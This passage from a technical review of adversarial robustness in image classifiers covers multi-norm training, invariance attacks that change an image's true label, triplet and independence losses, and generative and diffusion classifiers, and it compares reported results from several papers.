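$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\big\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big\|_2\Big]$$

S is the set of changes the attack may make, and in practice the average is over the training images. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference in a network's loss under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the logits. If neither can move them far, a network that resists one attack should also do fairly well against the other. With the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell by 7.6 points after training on StAdv, instead of 24.3.

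They then added ℓ∞ attacks and ReColor, which shifts an image's colours. The budgets were 0.5 for ℓ2, 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColor. In the table, "union" covers all four attacks, including any the network had not yet been trained on.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
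| ℓ2 only, with penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Four attacks in turn, sampled | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Four attacks in turn, sampled, with penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| Four attacks in turn, max | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

The penalty alone raised the union accuracy of the ℓ2-trained network from 1.2% to 31.3% and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.7 points. The full sequence with sampling and the penalty took 26.9 hours. Training from scratch with the max objective took 61.1 hours and gave a higher union accuracy (37.4%) but a lower clean accuracy (84.3%). On CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning.

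### Why wider coverage leaves invariance attacks in place

All these methods give every perturbed image the original label. If one of the perturbation sets contains an image whose true label has changed, the union of the sets contains it too, and a network that predicts the original label throughout the union misclassifies it. Adding another set can't remove that image from the union and may add more like it. Averaging over the sets or sampling from them doesn't avoid the problem, because a network satisfies those objectives perfectly only if it predicts the original label on every set.

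For example, the union of norm balls used on MNIST includes the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues' automated attack stayed within that ball and changed the human label of 21 out of 100 images. A network with perfect union accuracy on the original images would give all 21 altered images their old labels.

How much the added norms worsen the problem depends on their budgets. Tramèr and colleagues' ℓ0 attack changed an average of 25.9 pixels by more than 0.5 each, so the average ℓ1 change was at least 13. Many of those images would fall outside an ℓ1 budget of 10. But Croce and Hein's convex-hull argument suggests that a network may also give the same answer on images outside both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls but inside their convex hull, even though training never included them. They found that networks trained with quite different pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets had similar ℓ2 robustness, as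 the argument implies.

Training against an additional norm can remove the advantage of a misleading feature without encouraging the network to use the true one. In Tramèr and colleagues' mathematical model, the misleading feature x₂ is always −1 or +1, so ℓ∞ noise of 0.99 can't flip it. Adding an ℓ1 budget of 1.5 would make x₂ easy to flip, but the true feature x₁ is even easier to flip because it is always −0.5 or +0.5. A rule based on either feature would have a union accuracy of 0%, while a constant answer would score 50%.

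Dai and colleagues' penalty discourages any movement of the logits, even when the label stays the same. Suppose the permitted set includes the edit that turned a goose into a terrier and moved the two logits from 8 and 1 to 4 and 3. The penalty for this partly correct response is about 4.5, and it would be zero if the logits had not moved.

These arguments are about what the objectives reward, and the papers' main experiments don't test them. Their robustness scores count an answer as correct when it matches the original label, so they can't detect an invariance attack. The closest measurement is of ABS, which resists attacks in several norms without adversarial training. On Tramèr and colleagues' ℓ0 images, it missed more label changes than an undefended network did.

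The filters that Tramèr and Boneh found in their multi-norm MNIST networks may also keep the networks from detecting a faint new stroke, much as Binary ABS's threshold does.

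## Can a network be trained on invariance examples directly?

A network can be trained on invariance examples directly, though the gains so far are small. An invariance example is an image altered until people give it a new label. Training on it with the new label teaches the network that the change matters. Rauter and colleagues trained an MNIST network on invariance examples and sensitivity attacks at the same time. Their network gave the human label to 71% of a set of altered digits, compared with 57.9% for an adversarially trained network and 80% for a network with no defence.

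### More varied training data

Another option is to make the training data more varied, which requires no new labels. Tramèr and colleagues let the ℓ∞ attacker in adversarial training also rotate and shift each digit slightly. A slightly rotated "3" is still a "3", so the rotation and shift alone leave the original label correct.

Giving the attacker more options usually trains the network to ignore more kinds of change. But rotations and shifts also break some of the regularities that make over-robustness possible. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so a few pixels can predict the label well, even under heavy noise. Those pixels are less informative when the digits are rotated or shifted.

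More varied data can also bring differently labelled images closer together. If the balls around two such images overlap, no network can give every point in each ball the label of the image at its centre.

With the rotations and shifts, the networks' labels for the invariance images matched people's labels more often. But the labels from networks trained with large budgets still matched less often than the undefended network's did.

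Tramèr and colleagues' mathematical model suggests why. More varied data correspond to a larger k, which makes the misleading feature x₂ less reliable. Raising k from 1.05 to 2 lowers the accuracy of a rule based on x₂ from 97.6% to 75%. But at a budget of 0.99, the true rule's robust accuracy remains 0%, so adversarial training still favours x₂. The rotations and shifts would also leave some misleading features almost unchanged, such as the number of pixels brighter than 0.5.

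### An early test on faces

Tang and colleagues had already tried training on invariance examples with FaceNet, a network used to check whether two photographs show the same person. Their attack, which has no norm budget, uses a generative model to change the apparent gender of a face while keeping FaceNet's output close to its output for the original photograph. Thirty annotators judged the results for 1,000 photographs, and the average success rate was 69.8%.

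Tang and colleagues randomly split the altered faces in half, retrained FaceNet on one half and tested it on the other. For comparison, they retrained FaceNet on sensitivity attacks, using either PGD or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes a single step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The retraining data also included the unaltered photographs in the table.

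| FaceNet retrained on | Unaltered photographs | Invariance examples | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance examples | 99.0% | 55.4% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| FGSM | 99.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 99.7% | 14.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Training on sensitivity attacks gave little protection against invariance attacks. Training on invariance examples helped much more, but FaceNet still classified only 55.4% of the held-out examples correctly. Even that figure may overstate its robustness, because the training and test faces came from the same generative model and FaceNet could have learned to recognise that model's quirks.

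The high scores in the last two columns are weak evidence of robustness, because Tang and colleagues made all the test images by attacking the original FaceNet, not the retrained versions. The version retrained on invariance examples was trained without FGSM images, yet it got 98.7% of them right. Sensitivity attacks designed for the old parameters may fail after any kind of retraining.

### Five hundred relabelled digits

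Rauter and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, with human labels. Their network has the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.9% of the test images correctly, which is surprisingly high, since Mądry and colleagues reported 99.2% for their network. For adversarial training, Rauter and colleagues repeatedly generated 1,000 PGD images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and updated the network on them.

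Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm generated 500 invariance examples by moving digits towards similar digits of another class. Ten people labelled each image, and the most common answer became its label. This took only 5,000 judgements, because the algorithm does not use the network, so the same images and labels can be used throughout training.

Not all 500 images were true invariance examples. Tramèr and colleagues' automated attacks succeeded 21% to 55% of the time, and at those rates only about 105 to 275 of the images would show a new digit. The rest would be distorted but still show the original digit.

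The tests used all 10,000 unaltered test images, 100 PGD images, and 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand. The hand-altered images strengthen the experiment because a network can't do well on them just by learning patterns specific to the algorithm that generated its training examples.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under sensitivity attack | Accuracy on invariance images |
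|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary, then invariance examples with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary, then invariance examples with algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
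| Both kinds of attack at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

A single test on 100 images can only give a whole-number percentage, so figures such as 57.9% and 52.1% are odd, and Rauter and colleagues don't explain them. Differences of a point or two in the last two columns mean little in any case.

When Rauter and colleagues further trained an adversarially trained network on the relabelled examples, its accuracy on invariance images rose by about 9 points, but its accuracy under sensitivity attack fell by almost 37 points. The second stage of training contained no PGD images, so the loss no longer penalised the network for changing its prediction under small perturbations. Each update could therefore undo the earlier protection, as in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

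The gain of 9 points may have come from further training undoing some of the adversarial training, rather than from the invariance examples. All three of the adversarially trained network's scores moved towards those of the ordinary network, which is consistent with this explanation. The same 500 examples did not help the ordinary network, whose accuracy on invariance images fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.9%. Rauter and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the adversarially trained network on 500 unaltered digits, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on the invariance examples.

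### Why the algorithm's labels fail

Training with the algorithm's labels instead of human labels did much more damage. The ordinary network's clean accuracy fell to 7.9%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

Rauter and colleagues say the algorithm labels each image it produces with the starting image's label. If so, the label is wrong whenever the attack succeeds, and training on it teaches the network to ignore changes that should alter its prediction. If they instead used the algorithm's target digit, the label is wrong whenever the attack fails. At Tramèr and colleagues' success rates, 21% to 55% of the labels would be wrong in the first case and 45% to 79% in the second.

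The results don't show whether the networks were trained on old or new labels. When the adversarially trained network learned from the algorithm's labels, its clean accuracy stayed at 92.0% while its accuracy on invariance images halved, which fits training on old labels. But the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images collapsed, which is easier to explain if many unchanged digits had received new labels.

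### Training on both attacks at once

To preserve the protection against sensitivity attacks, Rauter and colleagues started again from the ordinary network and trained it on examples of both attacks. Each iteration used 1,000 new PGD images and the same 500 relabelled invariance examples. The resulting network was 79.0% accurate under sensitivity attack and 71.0% accurate on invariance images. It was less accurate under sensitivity attack than the network trained only adversarially, and less accurate on invariance images than the ordinary network.

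Rauter and colleagues therefore compare the networks with a mixed score. If a share ψ of the attacks are invariance attacks and the rest are sensitivity attacks, the score is

$$S(\psi) = \psi\,A_{\mathrm{inv}} + (1-\psi)\,A_{\mathrm{sens}}$$

where A_inv and A_sens are the network's accuracies on the two kinds of attack. For equal shares, ψ is 0.5 and the scores are:

- simultaneous training: (71.0 + 79.0) / 2 = 75.0%;
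- adversarial training: (57.9 + 88.9) / 2 = 73.4%;
- ordinary training: (80.0 + 0.0) / 2 = 40.0%.

Simultaneous training has the highest score when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898. Adversarial training does better if invariance attacks are rarer than that, and ordinary training does better if they are more common.

The 1.6-point lead at equal shares is too small to mean much, because with only 100 images per test, each network's mixed score has a standard error of about three points.

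The case for simultaneous training is stronger if the attacker can choose the type of attack. Against an attacker who knew each network's weakness, the simultaneously trained network would have 71.0% accuracy (under invariance attacks), compared with 57.9% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for the ordinary network.

These scores also depend on when training stops. Accuracy under both attacks fluctuated during simultaneous training, and after 923 iterations it reached 87% under sensitivity attack and 76% on invariance images. Rauter and colleagues give this as an example of what early stopping could achieve, but they don't describe a separate set of images for choosing the iteration. Choosing it by the test scores makes a network seem better than it is, especially when the scores fluctuate and each test has only 100 images.

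Even at iteration 923, accuracy on invariance images was below the ordinary network's 80%. The examples seem to have limited the harm from adversarial training without making the network better at detecting changes of label. A smaller training budget might have given a similar compromise without human labelling, since Tramèr and colleagues found that smaller budgets caused less harm. Rauter and colleagues tried only one budget. They list other budgets, more invariance examples, other data sets and larger networks as future work.

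The PGD images were also more varied, because new ones were generated in every iteration to target the network's current weaknesses, while the 500 invariance examples never changed. A network could memorise those 500 images without learning what makes a "3" different from a "5". Generating new invariance examples against the current network would test this, but people would have to label each new batch.

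### A triplet loss for both attacks

A loss function can also use invariance examples to shape the network's internal representations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh, 2022) proposed such a loss for MNIST. This loss builds on the triplet loss that *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) used against sensitivity attacks.

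A triplet consists of an anchor image a, a "positive" image p of the same class and a "negative" image n of a different class. Let h(x) be the list of values in the network's last layer before the logits. The triplet loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{trip}}(a,p,n) = \max\big(0,\; D(h(a),h(p)) - D(h(a),h(n)) + m\big)$$

Here m is a chosen margin, and D measures the angle between two representations:

$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

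D is 0 when the representations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If the margin is 0.5, the positive is 0.3 from the anchor and the negative is 0.6 from it, the loss is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2. Training can reduce the loss by moving the positive closer to the anchor or the negative further away. The loss reaches zero once the negative is at least 0.5 further from the anchor than the positive.

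Mao and colleagues used a PGD-attacked image as the anchor and unaltered images as the positive and negative. For the negative, they chose the closest image of another class in the current batch, because most other images are already so far from the anchor that the network learns nothing from them. Compared with adversarial training, their method raised robust accuracy under PGD with 20 random starts from 93.87% to 96.79% on MNIST and from 45.21% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10.

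Ovalle and colleagues add a separate triplet for invariance attacks:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ L_{\mathrm{ce}}(f(x_a), y) + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{trip}}(x_a, x_s, x_n) + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{trip}}(x_a, x_v, x_n) + \lambda_3 L_{\mathrm{norm}} \Big]$$

The sum runs over the training images, and the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the importance of each added term.

- The cross-entropy loss, L_ce, rewards the correct label y on the unaltered image x_a.
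- The sensitivity triplet pulls x_s, an FGSM-attacked version of x_a, towards x_a and pushes away x_n, an unaltered image of another class.
- The invariance triplet does the same with x_v, a version of x_a that Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm has altered.
- The last term, L_norm, adds up the lengths of the representations and keeps them from growing. The triplets can't do this because D depends only on direction.

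Ovalle and colleagues made one sensitivity attack and one invariance attack from each MNIST image. They used adversarial training with FGSM as their baseline and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM images | Invariance images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| Baseline with sensitivity triplet | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| Baseline with both triplets | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

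The sensitivity triplet slightly raised accuracy on FGSM images and lowered accuracy on invariance images by about 3 points, as one would expect from a trade-off. Adding the invariance triplet raised accuracy on invariance images by about 5 points, to 2 points above the baseline. According to the 2022 abstract, the method improves both defences, but its accuracy on FGSM images is only 0.03 points above the baseline. In the published version, Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2023) claim an improvement only in the combined defence.

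FGSM is too weak to establish robustness to sensitivity attacks. In Mao and colleagues' tests, an undefended MNIST network kept 34.48% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD. A score of 98.98% under FGSM therefore doesn't rule out a much lower score under PGD. Ovalle and colleagues also give no perturbation budget for either attack, and they tested only on MNIST, so their results are hard to compare with anyone else's.

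### Invariance examples in the "positive" role

A more basic problem with the invariance triplet is that the positive image is supposed to have the same class as the anchor, but a successful invariance attack changes the class. If x_a is a "3" and x_v is the same image redrawn as a "5", the triplet trains the network to represent the "5" like the "3", which encourages the failure the method is meant to prevent.

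Tang and colleagues had pointed out this problem for a related method, adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of an original image and its attacked version. On MNIST, logit pairing raised accuracy under sensitivity attacks to 98.5%, but accuracy under invariance attacks was only 14.2%. They concluded that pairing makes no sense when the two images belong to different classes, and used ordinary adversarial training for the invariance examples in their FaceNet experiment.

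The score on invariance images may have gone up in Ovalle and colleagues' experiment partly because many of the attacks failed. When the altered image still looks like the original digit, it belongs in the positive role, and the triplet usefully trains the network on distorted digits.

The scoring could also explain the result. Ovalle and colleagues don't say which label counts as correct on the invariance images, and they describe no human labelling. If they used the original labels, a higher score means that the network gave the original label more often, including on images that now show a different digit. The choice of label made a large difference for the certified network that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

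The formula may also not match the code, and the network may have learned to group each invariance example with its new class. Without the labels and the code, we can't tell whether the rise from 82.49% to 87.80% is an improvement in oracle accuracy.

A triplet that matches the definitions of the two attacks would put the invariance example in the negative role:

$$L_{\mathrm{trip}}(x_a,\, x_s,\, x_v)$$

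Contrastive training pulls a harmlessly altered image towards the original and pushes away an altered image whose label has changed. Chen, Ji and Evans use this method for text. On MNIST, it would still need human labels to remove failed attacks, because otherwise it would push apart two images that people read as the same digit.

### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of Rauter and colleagues' or Ovalle and colleagues' experiments on a larger image data set. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) also trains on class-changing inputs, but its aim is to give people realistic explanations, such as what a rejected loan applicant would need to change. The method alters each chosen input until the network assigns it to a new class, then trains the network so that such inputs resemble real members of that class. This also improved resistance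 to sensitivity attacks. But the method searches for changes that alter the network's answer, whereas an invariance attack depends on a change that leaves the answer the same.

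## Can the loss force a network to use all the class information?

Changing the loss can make a network use more of the class information, but no loss tried so far has made one use all of it. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a loss that penalises a network for leaving class information out of its decision. On digits whose training images contained a misleading clue, it cut the error rate from 57% to 35% with the same architecture. They did not report any tests of the new network against sensitivity attacks, so the result doesn't show protection against both kinds of attack. Later researchers have pursued a similar aim with generative classifiers. Some of these resist sensitivity attacks, but the main experiments did not include invariance attacks.

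### Why cross-entropy stops early

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. It depends only on p, so the network can lower it using any feature that predicts the label.

Suppose every "3" in the training set has a white pixel at one spot on its left edge, and each of the other digits has a white pixel at its own spot. A network that detects these pixels can bring its loss close to zero without using the shapes of the digits. The shape also identifies the label, but learning it too would hardly lower the loss further.

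Jacobsen and colleagues describe this in terms of mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. With ten equally common digits, this information can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Minimising cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the logits. If the white pixel already supplies all 3.3 bits, the shape can't add any more information about the label.

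Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) observed this kind of early stop in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They trained a network to spot toxic comments in a data set where mentions of a demographic group are a misleading clue to toxicity. On comments where the clue gave the right answer, the gradient of the loss soon fell towards zero. These comments were the majority, so most of the data then had almost no effect on the network's training.

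### A network that discards nothing

An ordinary network loses information at many layers, which makes it hard to find out what it has ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network, F. Its output has as many numbers as its input, and running it backwards recovers the input exactly. One output number per class serves as that class's logit, and these logits are the class variables, z_s. The remaining outputs are the nuisance variables, z_n, which have no effect on the predicted label. For example, a network with 784 input pixels and ten classes has 774 nuisance variables.

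The design lowers accuracy only a little. On ImageNet, the invertible network had an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for an ordinary 18-layer ResNet and 24.7% for a 50-layer one.

Invertibility allows an attack that Jacobsen and colleagues call metameric sampling:

1. Run one image through the network and keep its class variables, z_s.
2. Run a second image through the network and keep its nuisance variables, z̃_n.
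3. Put the two sets together and run the network backwards:

$$x_{\mathrm{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$$

The new image has exactly the same logits as the first image, so the network gives it the same label with the same confidence. But if the network was trained with cross-entropy, the new image looks like the second image. Jacobsen and colleagues made their ImageNet pictures with identical probabilities this way. An ordinary ResNet with 152 layers can't run backwards, so for that network they used 3,000 gradient steps to match the logits approximately and found the same failure. The method has no perturbation budget, so the invariance attacks it finds are unbounded.

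If swapping the nuisance variables changes the digit that people see, those variables must contain class information. Jacobsen and colleagues checked this by training a second classifier on the nuisance variables alone. Its error rate on MNIST was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the original network, which ignores those variables and uses only the logits.

### The independence cross-entropy loss

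Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy is to drive the class information out of the nuisance variables. An invertible network keeps everything in the image, so the information about the label splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n)$$

The last term is what the class variables add for someone who already knows the nuisance variables. The data determine the total, so lowering I(y; z_n) must raise the other part. The full loss, which builds on what the paper calls independence cross-entropy, is

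$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \Big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s) \;+\; \log D_\phi(y\mid z_n) \;-\; \log\big(p(z_n)\,|\det J|\big)\Big]$$

- **Classifier:** −log p_θ(y | z_s) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the logits.
- **Nuisance classifier:** D is a second network, with parameters φ, that tries to predict the label from z_n. Training adjusts φ to raise log D and adjusts the main network's parameters, θ, to lower it. If D gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99, this term is −0.01. If D can only guess among ten digits, it is −2.3, so the main network lowers its loss by making D guess.
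- **Likelihood:** The last term rewards nuisance variables that follow a simple distribution, p, in which they are independent of each other and of the logits. J is the matrix of derivatives of F, and its determinant corrects for the way F stretches or shrinks the space of images. This term also makes training more stable.

The method depends on a strong nuisance classifier. If D is too weak to find the class information, the main network can lower its loss by making that information harder to detect instead of moving it to the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore ran two checks after training. First, they repeated metameric sampling and found that changing the nuisance variables now altered a digit's style but not its class. Second, they trained a new classifier on the nuisance variables, and its error rate was 27.70%, up from 0.34%. The logits' error rate on clean test images hardly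 changed, at 0.38%.

An error rate of 27.70% is still far below the 90% expected from guessing. By Fano's inequality, a classifier that correctly identifies one of ten digits 72.3% of the time must have at least 1.6 bits of information about the label. The nuisance variables therefore still contained at least about half of the 3.3 bits.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jacobsen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the logits keep all the class information when the images change. Let 𝒟 be the distribution of training images and 𝒜 the distribution after an adversary has changed it. The theorem has three conditions:

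- **Independence:** in training, the nuisance variables hold no information about the label, so I_𝒟(y; z_n) = 0.
- **No new clues:** the change doesn't make the nuisance variables more informative, so I_𝒜(y; z_n) ≤ I_𝒟(y; z_n).
- **No synergy:** knowing the nuisance variables doesn't make the class variables more informative, so I_𝒜(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I_𝒜(y; z_s).

The proof is short. Independence and the absence of new clues make I_𝒜(y; z_n) zero, so the equation for the split leaves I_𝒜(y; x) = I_𝒜(y; z_s | z_n). Without synergy, the class variables alone hold at least this much. They can't hold more than the image they come from, so

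$$I_{\mathcal{A}}(y;z_s) = I_{\mathcal{A}}(y;x)$$

The right-hand side of the published theorem uses the training distribution, I_𝒟(y; x), but the proof supports only the version above. The two versions differ if the change itself destroys information, for example by blurring the digits.

The nuisance classifier's score shows that the independence condition failed on MNIST. The same reasoning then gives a weaker guarantee, which allows the logits to lack as much class information as the nuisance variables held in training. On MNIST, that could be half the total or more.

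The other two conditions rule out many invariance attacks by assumption. An attack that leaves the logits unchanged can change only the nuisance variables. If those variables then reveal the new digit, they have become more informative, which one condition rules out. If the new digit depends on both sets of variables together, there may be synergy, which the other condition rules out.

High mutual information between the logits and the label also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose an attacker redraws every "3" as a "5" and every "5" as a "3" without changing the logits. The logits still determine the true digit, so their mutual information with the label is as high as before, but the network misclassifies all of these images.

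### Digits with a misleading clue

To test the loss, Jacobsen and colleagues created shiftMNIST, which adds a clue about the class to each training digit and makes that clue unavailable or uninformative at test time. In one version, the clue is the position of a single pixel on the left border, and the test images don't have this pixel. In the other, each class has its own type of background texture in training, and the test images pair textures and digits at random. The table gives error rates.

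| Network and loss | Pixel present | Pixel removed | Textures matched | Textures random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 73.80% | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 57.09% | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 0.02% | 34.73% | 0.53% | 59.99% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of almost 38 points for the pixel and around 28 for the textures. Those figures compare an invertible network trained with the new loss to a ResNet trained with cross-entropy, so they combine the effects of the loss and the architecture. On the invertible network alone, the new loss reduced the error rate by about 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the textures. Even with the new loss, the network misclassified more than a third of the digits when one pixel that people would barely notice was removed.

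The errors on the pixel version are technically sensitivity failures, because removing a border pixel changes the network's answer but not the true label. They still suggest excessive invariance, since a network that had learned the digits' shapes would not rely on the pixel. A direct test of excessive invariance would keep the pixel and replace the digit.

The paper does not report results for norm-bounded attacks of either kind on the network trained with the new loss, and the loss was tested only on MNIST and shiftMNIST. A network could pass the metameric test and still change its classification when an attacker adds faint noise to an image.

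### From invertible networks to generative classifiers

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, kept the invertible network but did away with the nuisance variables. Each class has a centre in the output space, and an image gets the label of the nearest centre, measured over all the output numbers. In simplified form, the loss is

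$$L = -\log q(x) \;-\; \beta \log q(y\mid x)$$

where q(x) is the probability density that the network assigns to the image and q(y | x) is the probability it gives the correct label. A small β favours an accurate model of the images, and a large β favours accurate labels. At a middle setting, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.27%, compared with 6.51% for a ResNet.

Using every output number doesn't ensure that the network uses every feature that defines a class. When Ardizzone and colleagues ran the network backwards to generate frogs, it produced only textures, which they took as a sign that it recognised frogs by texture alone. They did not examine adversarial robustness.

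This network is a generative classifier, which estimates how probable the image is under each label, p(x | y), and picks the label with the highest p(x | y)p(y). An ordinary classifier instead estimates how probable each label is given the image, p(y | x). ABS is also a generative classifier, and it missed about 23 of 55 label changes in Tramèr and colleagues' tests.

Li and colleagues argue that generative classifiers should rely less on shortcuts, because a model of p(x | y) has to account for the whole input. A model that captured only the white pixel would model the other 783 poorly. On five benchmarks where shortcuts learned in training fail at test time, their generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones. The largest gain was on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, where accuracy on the worst-affected group was 79.4%, compared with 32.9% for the best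 ordinary method. On the toxic comments, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 58.1% to 61.4%, but accuracy on ordinary test data fell from about 90% to 79.8%.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, give a reason for doubt. The loss of a model that accounts for both image and label splits into two terms:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) \;-\; \log p(y\mid x)$$

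If a model assigns equal probability to all ten classes regardless of the image, the second term is 3.3 bits. At Fetaya and colleagues' rate of about 3.5 bits per colour value, the first term is roughly 10,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, so the label accounts for about 0.03% of the loss. A generative model therefore has to describe the whole image, but connecting each part of it to the label barely reduces the loss. When Ardizzone and colleagues trained their network in this traditional way, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 61.75%.

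Fetaya and colleagues also tested sensitivity attacks on a generative classifier that could reject improbable images. A gradient-free attack designed to avoid rejection never succeeded on MNIST within an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, but it always succeeded on CIFAR-10 within a budget of only 33/255. The model assigned a low probability to blends of two digits, but it assigned a higher probability to blends of two photographs than to the photographs themselves. An attacker could therefore move a photograph from one class to another without triggering a rejection. Fetaya and colleagues also proved that even a nearly perfect generative model can be open to undetectable attacks on about half its inputs.

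Results on ImageNet were similar. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) scaled up Ardizzone and colleagues' method in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* and reached 67.30% to 76.27% accuracy, depending on β. A standard ResNet-50 reached 77.40% with about half the computation. Mackowiak and colleagues found that the immunity to adversarial attacks reported on simpler data did not carry over to ImageNet, although their model was good at detecting attacks.

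### Accuracy and computing cost

More recent generative classifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image x, one adds random noise ε to get a noisy version x_t, where t sets the amount of noise. The model then predicts the noise once for each possible label, and the label with the smallest error wins:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\big\|_2^2$$

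Averaging over enough noise takes 100 to 250 runs of the model for each label. Autoregressive models need less computation. They cut the image into pieces and predict each piece from the earlier ones, which gives the probability of the whole image in a single run. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) compares the computation required on 100 ImageNet classes.

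| Classifier | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image | Cost relative to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.90% | 4.1 | 1 |
| Invertible (Mackowiak and colleagues) | 51.12% | 9.2 | 2 |
| Diffusion | 90.30% | 415,056 | about 100,000 |
| Autoregressive | 89.32% | 4,649 | about 1,100 |

The invertible network's 51.12% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the 67.30% or more that Mackowiak and colleagues reported on the harder task of distinguishing all 1,000 classes.

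Researchers have since reduced the computation needed. *Noise Matters* (2025) learns which noise to add. This took about 24% of the time needed to average over five random draws, and accuracy was 3.19% higher. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) averaged an autoregressive model's predictions over 20 random orders of the pieces. This method scored 81.3% on ImageNet, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier, and was up to 25 times faster. DINOv2, a strong ordinary classifier, scored 82.7%.

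These studies also measured accuracy on unusual images such as sketches. Chen, Inouye and Gao found that their autoregressive classifier was no more accurate on such images than ordinary networks. They therefore suggested that diffusion classifiers are robust because they learn from noisy images, not because they model p(x | y). But Sudakov and colleagues' autoregressive model scored 45.9% on sketches, above both the diffusion classifier (36.7%) and DINOv2 (35.4%), which counts against that explanation. Neither study reports adversarial attacks in its main experiments.

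### Diffusion classifiers under attack

The strongest results against sensitivity attacks come from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 test images with AutoAttack and StAdv.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
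| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

Three older generative classifiers scored between 0% and 8.20% under the ℓ∞ attack. The Robust Diffusion Classifier does better than the plain version because it first changes each colour value in the image by up to 8/255, so that the diffusion model assigns the image a higher probability. It needed no adversarial training, which may explain why it resists several kinds of attack.

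Adversarial training nevertheless remains the usual choice. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on it, and diffusion models can help by supplying training images and features without adding computation when the classifier is in use. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tested a less compute-intensive method, training small classifiers on the features of an existing diffusion model. These classifiers gained some robustness but remained less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

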